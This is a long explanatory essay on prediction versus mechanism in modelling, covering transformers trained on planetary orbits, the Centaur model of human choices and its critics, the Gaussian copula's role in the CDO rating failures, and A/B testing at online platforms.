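People can sometimes infer part of a mechanism from how something behaves, if they already know a lot about how such things work. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found that they were slightly biased. A table of how often each face came up is enough to predict future rolls. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes went further by considering how people make dice. The last cut is the hardest to get even, which would leave one axis slightly longer or shorter than the other two, and the hollowed-out spots make some faces lighter. These two flaws explained the bias of one of the pair, a white die, provided that its axis from 3 to 4 was slightly short. Anyone who found the die could check that axis with calipers, but measuring the die couldn't test the table,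 which only records the results of rolls.

A model can be transparent without being mechanistic, like the table of frequencies, which anyone can read but which contains no mechanism. Conversely, a neural network might compute the real forces in a system without anybody noticing. To test whether networks do this, researchers have trained them on planetary orbits, where physicists already know the forces.

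### A network that predicts orbits

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This describes the planets' paths very accurately but does not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law for the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The same law covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

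Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that positions became symbols, like words in a text, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next symbol. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems outside its training data.

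According to Newton, what happens next depends only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the system's state. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network which had learned this would use the state when it had to generalise from a few examples. Their test, the inductive bias probe, works like this:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components.
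2. Train the network further on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, and check whether orbits in similar states tend to get similar predictions.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on an oracle, a simple model that received the true state as its input. The transformer did much worse. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

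They then tried force itself. They trained the network further on the planets of our own solar system, supplying the correct force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle that simply averaged the two most similar known states predicted them well. Next they repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems the search found five different laws. One was

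$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When the researchers applied the search to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

The poor force predictions are stronger evidence than the strange formulas, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions are erratic it returns whatever happens to fit them. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its orbit contains almost no information about that mass, which is part of the force law. This could have made the test unfair, but Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with the problem. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the calculation. In the larger test, they supplied two correct forces from every orbit. They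 also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Here the state is the arrangement of pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 examples, and compared the labels $\hat m(x)$ and $\hat m(x')$ that a network then predicted for two games $x$ and $x'$. If the network generalises by board, then

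$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same board}\big)$$

should be close to 1. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer that had trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on this measure. One that had never trained on any games scored 0.71.

Yet the trained network's preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. The researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board from the moves, and these often produced boards with pieces in the wrong place but exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Predicting the next move requires knowing only enough about the board to work out which moves are legal, and the networks had apparently learned little more than that.

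### A network that computes forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three features of the design and changed each in turn.

The first was the division of space into bins. A transformer starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, so at first it treats two adjacent positions as no more related than two random words. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear formula could recover only about 86% of the variation in the coordinates from the earlier network's internal representation of the bins. A circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot measure distances accurately is unlikely to compute a force that depends on them, so the team gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

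This let small errors grow until planets fell into the star or flew off to infinity, because the network, like the learned weather models, builds a long forecast from its own output. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes it predicted orbits better than the version with bins did, but its method was still closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's law of gravity. The quantities the researchers could read most accurately from its internal activity were the dimensions and orientation of an ellipse.

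The third change was to let the network see only the two latest positions instead of a hundred. Newton's laws explain why that should matter. If $\vec r_i$ is a planet's position relative to its star at step $i$, $M$ is the star's mass and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM}{|\vec r_i|^3}\,\vec r_i$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of the star. Two positions aren't enough to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to compute something equivalent to the pull.

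| Positions the network could see | Variation in force readable from the network | Variation in ellipse measurements readable from the network | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% | less accurate |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% | more accurate |

### Who supplied the physics

These results show that an ordinary transformer trained only on positions can learn to compute a force, including how its pull weakens with distance.

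But people supplied part of the theory. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They call this a minimal assumption, and it is much weaker than the law of gravity, since any force that depends only on position would satisfy it. An earlier team, which recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, supplied considerably more theory by building Newton's laws of motion into its network.

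Someone studying an unfamiliar process would not know which context to choose. They would usually try several and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Here they would have chosen the hundred positions, because the network that fitted Kepler's ellipses made better long-range forecasts than the Newtonian one.

Liu and colleagues' simulation was also simpler than the earlier study's, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, whereas the stars in the earlier study varied tenfold in mass. A star's mass cannot be calculated from two positions alone, so the same design would have needed at least one more position to work in the earlier study.

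The evidence is also open to doubt. The researchers found the forces using linear formulas that recover a chosen quantity from the network's activity, and they acknowledge that this requires knowing in advance what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that such formulas cannot show which of several recoverable quantities a network uses.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism will predict much better in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible in some cases, such as after a spacecraft briefly fires its engine. A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions will mix the old orbit with the new one for a long time, while a network that uses only the last two can predict correctly again once it has two positions from after the burn. But the two-position network has no input for the engine, so it cannot predict what the burn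 will do. It would probably also fail at distances from the star beyond those in its training orbits, because nothing in its design makes the pull keep falling with the square of the distance.

### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Psychologists have no equivalent of Newton's law for the mind. They have many smaller theories, each covering one kind of task. A standard one, the Rescorla–Wagner model, describes how people learn which of several slot machines pays best. The person keeps an estimate $V$ of each machine's value and, after receiving a reward $r$ from a machine, updates it:

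$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

If $\alpha$ and the estimate are both 0.5, a win (a reward of 1) raises the estimate to 0.75 and a loss (a reward of 0) lowers it to 0.25. The person usually, but not always, picks the machine with the highest estimate. This is a proposed mechanism because it implies that something in the brain tracks these values, and brain recordings could provide evidence against it.

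In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote the records of 160 psychology experiments, covering about 60,000 people and 10.7 million choices, as plain text. They then trained Llama, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. The resulting model, Centaur, adjusts Llama through extra parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number.

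The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the choice a person made, so lower is better. The percentages in brackets are the scores converted back into typical probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
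| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| A slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. They also tested Centaur on modified versions of experiments in its training data. One replaced spaceships with flying carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option game. Centaur predicted answers to logical reasoning questions better than Llama did, although the researchers had kept logical reasoning out of its training.

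Centaur had an advantage in the comparison because it could use each person's earlier choices to adapt to them, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of constants for everybody. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately.

### Critics of Centaur

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They mainly argue that a theory of the mind has to rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling events more easily as the years pass. Centaur could probably learn to predict either pattern if it appeared in the training data, so its success with real data doesn't show why people behave as they do and not in these other ways.

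They also ask what anyone could conclude if Centaur had predicted badly. The fault might lie in the training data, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion constants, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. By contrast, small errors in the predicted orbit of Mercury counted against Newton's theory in particular, and helped lead physicists to Einstein's.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, and report that it behaves very implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

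Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. (Wei Liu is not the Liu who led the orbit study.) They took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one of them, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the text:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
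|---|---|
| The record of the task, without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with a false instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the person's sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. The last row is their best evidence, because a bare list of letters contains nothing about trees or gardens. It also suggests that the cognitive models were easy to beat on those two tasks. The false instruction is a less convincing test, because the participants never received it and their recorded answers did not follow it, so a good predictor of their choices should ignore it. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use some of what the altered versions left out.

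Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. Suppose someone playing two slot machines repeats their last choice 90% of the time and switches only when the other machine starts paying better. A model that always assigns a 90% chance to repeating the last choice will predict most of their choices. But if the model plays by itself, it will switch 10% of the time regardless of what the machines pay, so it will never learn which one pays better.

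Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur for this fault in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* by feeding its own choices back to it. In one game, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted single choices less accurately but adapted more convincingly. In a second game, people explore more when they have many turns left, but Centaur did not reproduce this. The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not been trained on this task, and a specialised model predicted and imitated people's choices better.

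The first of these results is weaker than the others because the models had to predict choices from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner and not from people. The second seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who also let Centaur play that game by itself and found that it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. But the two teams looked at different features of play, and a model can match people's average earnings without adjusting to the number of turns left.

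Binz and colleagues also reported that the extra training made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of people's brain scans. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that language models without this training agreed with brain scans about as closely. Some of these models, given only a description of one well-known task, predicted people's choices in it about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues warn against the "ascription fallacy" of assuming that two systems work in the same way because they produce the same results. For example, aeroplanes and birds both fly, but an aeroplane's engine does not explain how birds fly.

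### Using Centaur to find a theory

Centaur's developers accept part of this criticism. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether the model pointed to a new theory of the mind, Marcel Binz replied that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". Binz hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories.

The original Centaur paper includes an example of this, from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its suggested explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this rule into an equation, which fitted the choices better than the three theories in the study the experiment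 came from. On a standard measure that penalises extra constants, where lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

That gap meant the rule was missing something predictable. The researchers found that in every choice that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new rule, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

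This is the most persuasive reply to the critics, since a model without a theory helped people improve a theory. Centaur supplied the target, and people recognised the pattern and wrote the equation. The rule still needs to be tested on a new experiment, because the researchers revised it after looking at the same choices they used to score it.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some modellers would say that none of this matters if the predictions are good. In their view, people use a model to get correct answers, a held-out test shows which model gives the most of them, and a mechanism is worth having only if it reduces the error.

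Some users want only correct answers. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not model how a protein folds, but Namazova and colleagues accept that it is extremely useful. A biologist who needs a protein's shape can use AlphaFold's prediction. Psychologists are less likely to want only correct answers. "The goal is not prediction", the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times. "The goal is understanding."

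The claim about held-out tests is harder to defend, even for someone who cares only about answers. A held-out test measures a model's error on one question. The orbit network predicted the next position almost perfectly but the force poorly, and Centaur was much better at predicting a person's next choice than at playing a whole game as a person would. A modeller can reply that each new question should have its own training data, which works if the data are available. *Gears vs Behavior* accepts that a model without a mechanism can predict very well when data are plentiful and neither the conditions nor the system will change. The Lucas critique concerns cases where the system does change.

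Defenders of understanding argue that people will eventually ask a question the data do not cover, and that they can answer it with a model of the mechanism but not with a fitted pattern. The orbit experiments partly support this. The oracle could infer forces from a few examples because it had the right description of the system. But the researchers supplied the masses, positions and velocities, and discovering that these were the quantities that mattered was a large part of Newton's achievement.

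Centaur is a counterexample to the second half. It had no explicit theory, yet it predicted the three-option game far better than the cognitive model did. The game was fairly close to Centaur's training data, which included games with two options and games with more than three, while the researchers had fitted the cognitive model only to the two-option version. Even so, the cognitive model, which did propose a mechanism, gave people's actual choices a typical probability of only 38%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options.

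## When the assumed theory is wrong

The cognitive model that barely beat random guessing on the three-option game came from a respected theory of learning. The third premise of the argument for danger is that a known functional form would have stayed accurate where the flexible learner fails. If the trusted form is also wrong, the learner's failure is no reason to prefer that form.

### Why more data do not help

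More data cannot cure misspecification. Let $f^*$ be the best possible prediction rule, which gives the average outcome for each set of inputs. Under squared error, the expected error of any other rule $f$ is

$$e(f) = e(f^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term is variation that nobody can predict from the inputs. With enough data, a flexible learner can bring the second term close to zero in the conditions the data cover. A misspecified theory cannot, because no choice of constants makes it match $f^*$.

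The usual margins of error measure uncertainty in a theory's constants, assuming its functional form is right. They shrink as data accumulate even if the form is wrong, which hides the error. A student who timed thousands of 90-degree pendulum swings and used the small-angle formula would get a very precise but badly wrong value for gravity.

*‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) describes how life insurers who sold annuities to couples used to assume that the deaths of husband and wife were independent. Suppose each has an 80% chance of living another ten years. If their deaths are independent, the chance that both die is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, so the insurer expects to still be paying at least one of them in 96% of cases. But people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse. If the chance that both die is really 8%, the insurer will still be paying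 in only 92% of cases. Better mortality tables for men and for women would not reveal the mistake, because both 80% figures are already correct. In 1996 Edward Frees, Jacques Carriere and Emiliano Valdez estimated that allowing for this dependence lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%.

A wrong functional form can be worse than none because people trust its predictions far from the data. A random forest also returns a number for every input, but its users have no particular reason to trust that number in new conditions, while users of a respected equation seem to have one.

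### How much a theory explains and how much it rules out

Completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in error that a theory attains, measures how much a misspecified form misses. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, calculated it for a three-constant version of prospect theory, using 8,906 answers about 25 two-outcome lotteries. The average squared error was 98.32 for the naive guess (the lottery's average payout), 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the best rule they could estimate from the same inputs. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore

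$$\frac{98.32 - 63.75}{98.32 - 61.87} = \frac{34.57}{36.45} \approx 0.95$$

The model's error is still about two-thirds as large as that of the naive guess. Almost all of this error arises because people give different answers about the same lottery, and no model can predict those differences from the prizes and probabilities alone.

Other established theories do much worse. Liang reports that experience-weighted attraction, a leading model of how people learn while playing the same game repeatedly, was only about 30% complete in one study. The researchers used flexible learners to find what the model missed. Players sorted the available actions into two classes and tended to alternate within each class. Adding this pattern to the model made it as accurate as the best flexible learner.

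High completeness can mean that a theory has found the right pattern, or that it is loose enough to fit almost any pattern. Restrictiveness separates these explanations by testing the theory on invented behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 random sets of values for the 25 lotteries. They required only that each value lie between the two prizes and never fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rises. For each random pattern $f$, they found the closest version of the theory and compared its error with that of the naive guess:

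$$\text{restrictiveness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d(\mathcal{F}, f)}{d(f_{\text{naive}}, f)}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the average squared gap between two sets of values, and $d(\mathcal{F}, f)$ is the smallest such gap over all settings of the theory's constants. A score of 0 means the theory can match every pattern, and a score of 1 means it matches them no better than the naive guess. If $d$ for a pattern is 200 with the naive guess and 60 with the theory, that pattern contributes 0.3 to the average.

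Prospect theory scored 0.29, or 0.28 in the later version that Liang cites, which means it was about 71% complete on computer-generated behaviour. It was 95% complete on real answers, but that figure is much less impressive beside the 71% than it looks alone. A theory gains little support from fitting the actual results if it would have fitted most other results nearly as well.

Fudenberg and colleagues also scored simpler theories of lotteries and some theories of how people make their first move in an unfamiliar game:

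| Theory | Constants | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Lotteries: prospect theory with only the weighting of probabilities | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Lotteries: expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Games: players reason to different depths about each other | 1 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Games: players treat the opponent's move as random and usually pick what pays best | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

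The last theory fits real behaviour less completely than prospect theory does, but its success is stronger evidence that it describes something real. None of the theories of games was more than 28% complete on any random pattern. Counting constants would not have shown how flexible prospect theory is, because using only three constants for 25 lotteries seems strict.

The restrictiveness score depends on which patterns the researchers consider conceivable. With small changes to how they drew the random values, prospect theory's score ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. The score also depends on the problem. It was 0.50 on a set of three-outcome lotteries, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for the theory.

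Both measures allow a theory's constants to be fitted after the data are seen. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) instead drew the constants from a range based on earlier studies, without fitting anything to the new answers. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, which assumes people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, kept only 3%. The functional forms ruled out little behaviour by themselves, while the earlier values of the constants ruled out most of the rest. A theory of this kind is therefore much more likely to fail a test if researchers set the constants before they see the data, and passing gives more reason to trust it.

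### The formula for joint defaults

The best-known recent failure of a trusted functional form was that of the Gaussian copula, which banks and credit rating agencies used to estimate losses on pools of debt. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each spouse's chance of dying by a given age, into a joint probability. Frees and colleagues used copulas in their work on annuities, and David X. Li, a statistician working in finance, adapted the idea to model defaults instead of deaths.

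The product that mattered most was the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Its creator pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes a typical structure in which the lowest tranche absorbs losses on the first 5% of the pool and the middle tranche absorbs the next 15%. Holders of the senior tranche lose money only if more than 20% of the pool defaults, so their risk depends heavily on whether many of the loans or bonds default together.

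In the common one-factor version of the model, each borrower $i$ has a score

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

and defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the borrower's own probability of default, $p$. The shared factor $Z$ can represent the state of the economy and $\varepsilon_i$ is the borrower's own luck. All of these follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, also called Gaussian. The constant $\rho$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores, and the simplest version uses the same $\rho$ for every pair.

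Oldrich Vasicek, who built the first such model in finance between 1987 and 1991, derived a formula for a very large pool of similar loans. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that more than a share $x$ of the loans default is

$$P(L > x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

Setting $x$ to 20% gives the chance that the senior tranche loses money:

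| Each loan's chance of default | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 6% | 15% | 17% |

With a 2% default rate, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 makes a loss almost 200 times as likely. An error in the default rate can have an even larger effect.

The Gaussian form also makes joint disasters rare in a way that $\rho$ does not control. Donnelly and Embrechts simulated 5,000 pairs of values from a Gaussian copula and another 5,000 from an alternative, the Gumbel copula, with nearly the same correlation of about 0.7. Both values in a pair were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 Gaussian pairs and 70 Gumbel pairs. At three standard deviations the counts were 1 and 5. A presentation from RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich, gives the general result for the Gaussian copula:

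$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P(X > t \mid Y > t) = 0$$

At any correlation below 1, however high, sufficiently extreme events happen almost independently. By symmetry, the same is true of extremely bad outcomes.

According to MacKenzie and Spears, Vasicek made this assumption with almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, and chose the correlation structure most familiar to mathematicians.

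### How banks and rating agencies set the constants

Derivatives traders at investment banks mostly used the copula for CDOs made of corporate debt. From 2003 and 2004 they could see market prices for standard tranches, so they solved the model for the correlation that reproduced each price. The correlation is a property of the pool, so it should have been the same for every tranche, but it was always higher for the senior tranches than for the middle ones. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, report that traders saw this "correlation skew" as evidence that the model was flawed. The traders fitted the skew by using a different correlation for each tranche, which is like using a different value of gravity for each angle of a pendulum's swing.

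The skew is only partly evidence about defaults. One interviewee pointed out that nobody would read the legal documents for a senior tranche that paid only 0.03% above the benchmark interest rate, so investors demanded more whatever the risk. But the model failed more visibly in May 2005. After Standard & Poor's cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford, no correlation could reproduce the market prices on some days. From 2007, this happened much more often. Modellers then kept the copula but replaced the fixed assumption that creditors recover 40% of a defaulted debt with a recovery rate that falls in bad times.

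The rating agencies applied simpler versions of the model to CDOs made up of mortgage-backed securities, each of which was already a tranche of a pool of mortgages. The agencies had little data on how such securities defaulted together, so they relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities of the same type, such as those based on subprime mortgages (loans to less creditworthy borrowers), at 0.3, the same number it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies took default probabilities from historical records, but subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, so their records covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession.

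Records from good years distort both constants. Few borrowers default, so the estimate of $p$ is too low. The data also contain no episode in which falling house prices hurt many borrowers at once, so a modest $\rho$ fits the data. On these assumptions, a bank could pool mediocre mortgage securities into a CDO and obtain the top rating, AAA, for most of it. When house prices fell, the securities failed together. Citigroup lost 34 billion dollars on CDOs of this kind, AIG 33 billion, Merrill Lynch 26 billion and UBS 22 billion.

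### How much blame the formula deserves

Salmon's *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) made Li's formula famous as a cause of the collapse. Salmon wrote that people largely ignored warnings about the formula's limits because it was making them so much money. Donnelly and Embrechts reply that a misuse of mathematics at worst contributed to the crisis. They stress that lenders who sold their mortgages on had little reason to check the borrowers, and that rating agencies advised on the products they rated. They also call the Gaussian copula too simple for its task, so they disagree with Salmon more about responsibility for the crisis than about the quality of the model.

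Li said in an interview with Puccetti and Scherer (2018), published as *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*, that the copula model "has nothing to do with the subprime crisis". Mortgage borrowers may repay early as well as default, and Li's model covers only default. This is a good reason not to use the model for mortgages, but it does not show that the model was uninvolved in the crisis, because rating agencies used models of the same family to rate securities built from mortgages.

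Li also doubted that a different copula would have prevented the crisis. Some modellers had proposed one based on Student's t distribution, which makes joint extremes more common, but users found that it barely changed the values of CDO tranches. The default rates support Li's doubt, because in the large-pool formula even a modest correlation gives the senior tranche a serious chance of loss once each loan has a 10% chance of default. The Gaussian copula's thin tails were a defect, but correcting them while keeping the default rates of the good years would probably have left the ratings far too high.

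MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on how people used the model. One group at each agency rated the mortgage securities, and another then rated the CDOs in almost the same way as pools of corporate debt. Banks could download the agencies' software and design products to pass. Two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had run optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn large AAA tranches. Such a search tends to find the securities whose risk the model underestimates most, so relying on the model made it less accurate.

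They also note that the derivatives traders, who used the most elaborate copula models, lost sums of around a billion dollars, which large banks could survive. This counts against the idea that the formula alone was ruinous. But the traders dealt in corporate debt, which did not fail on the scale of subprime mortgages, so the comparison is imperfect.

The copula was never a well-tested theory, which weakens the case as an argument against theory. Li called it an engineering solution without a theoretical justification. For companies, it at least had an economic interpretation, in which a firm defaults when the value of its assets falls too low. The agencies applied the same form to mortgage securities, where that interpretation hardly applies. The case doesn't support flexible learners either, because a neural network trained on the same records would have had no examples of a nationwide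 fall in house prices and would probably have made a similar mistake.

### When a known form deserves trust

A functional form deserves trust in a new setting if it has passed tests outside the data it was built on and its users can check its assumptions in that setting. The pendulum formula meets both conditions for small swings. Physicists have tested the laws behind it on many systems, from falling objects to planets, and anyone can check that a swing is small by measuring its angle.

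Passing a test is stronger evidence for a restrictive theory with constants fixed in advance than for a loose theory refitted to each new dataset. The strength of the evidence also depends on who chose the test cases. Liang describes a simple model of play in which people respond as if their opponent moves at random. It predicted choices very well in existing laboratory games. Drew Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict where the model would fail, used it to design new games, and asked people to play them. The simple model predicted their choices poorly. Its earlier success had depended on the kinds of game that researchers tend to choose.

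Even a form that passes such tests can give poorly calibrated forecasts, as the physics-based weather ensembles did for record heat.

The copula met neither condition when the agencies applied it to mortgage securities. No test had covered a general fall in house prices, and the agencies assumed that old default rates would continue. But people could have checked that assumption. Li told Puccetti and Scherer that a small team Li led before the crisis had modelled subprime loans and found new ones defaulting at three to seven times the rate of early ones. If that continued, the bonds in a leading index of subprime securities were worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar, but they were still trading at close to full price.

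## Raising revenue without understanding the customer

Banks lost tens of billions of dollars on securities whose ratings rested on a trusted formula, while internet companies make large profits from models with no formula for why people click, watch or buy. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took in 64.6 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier (Gerut, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026). Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and flexible learners help choose the posts and ads each person sees.

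### Why the firm can do without a theory

Suppose a website can show one of two ads. A visitor has a 2% chance of clicking on the first, which earns $1 per click, and a 1% chance of clicking on the second, which earns $3 per click. The first earns an average of 2 cents each time it is shown and the second earns 3, so the website should show the second. The website needs accurate click probabilities to make this choice, but it doesn't need to know why anyone clicks.

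A flexible learner can estimate these probabilities well, because most of the conditions that make fitting without a known functional form dangerous are absent here. A large website has a huge number of past clicks to learn from. Tomorrow's visitors mostly resemble today's, and when habits change, the firm can retrain its model on recent records. A wrong guess costs a fraction of a cent, and the firm finds out almost at once. There is also no established equation for clicking that would do better.

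A/B tests let the firm try new actions too. Suppose 2.00% of a random group of users who see the current version of a page click on something, and 2.02% of a group who see a changed version do. If $p$ is the click rate and each group has $n$ people, chance alone typically produces a difference of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100,000 people in each group, this is 0.063 percentage points, which would hide the improvement of 0.02 points. With 10 million, it is 0.006 points, so the improvement is easy to detect. A hundred successive changes that each raise revenue by 0.1% together raise it by about 10.5%, without anyone having to explain them.

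Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gathered industry knowledge about such tests at a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, they report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Even the biggest successes can look small. Meta said in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that its largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Its newer advertising models had larger effects, raising ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions, such as purchases, by 15.7%.

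An A/B test measures only what the firm records, and only while the test is running. A change that raises revenue during the test may stop doing so later, or it may leave users worse off.

### Short tests and long-run effects

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, although firms care more about results over a quarter or a year. Experts at the workshop agreed that the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign. Netflix researchers compared the results of 200 tests at two weeks and at two months, and found that the firm would have made the same decision in 95% of them. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

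Sigerson and colleagues also list some exceptions, several of which involve the quality of what users see:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from its ranking | After a month, users were more active by most measures | After two years, they were less active |
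| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the control group |

In each case, a two-week test would probably have favoured the lower-quality version.

Nobody knows how common such reversals are. The Netflix comparison stopped at two months, but both Facebook effects took longer to appear. Firms run few long experiments, and teams usually end a test early if its effect is very large, so the long experiments are unrepresentative. But the workshop participants thought that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make interesting papers.

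A firm can also miss a loss by averaging only over the users who stay. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) points out that clicks per active user can stay high while users leave. If 1,000 people make 10 clicks each and a change drives away 200 of them but raises the others' clicks to 11 each, clicks per active user rise by 10% while total clicks fall from 10,000 to 8,800.

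Long tests are expensive, so some firms train a model to predict the long-run effect from short-run measurements. The workshop participants were sceptical of black-box versions because managers want to know why a prediction moved. They also found it hard to beat the simplest method, which uses the short-run effect on a measure as a guide to its long-run effect.

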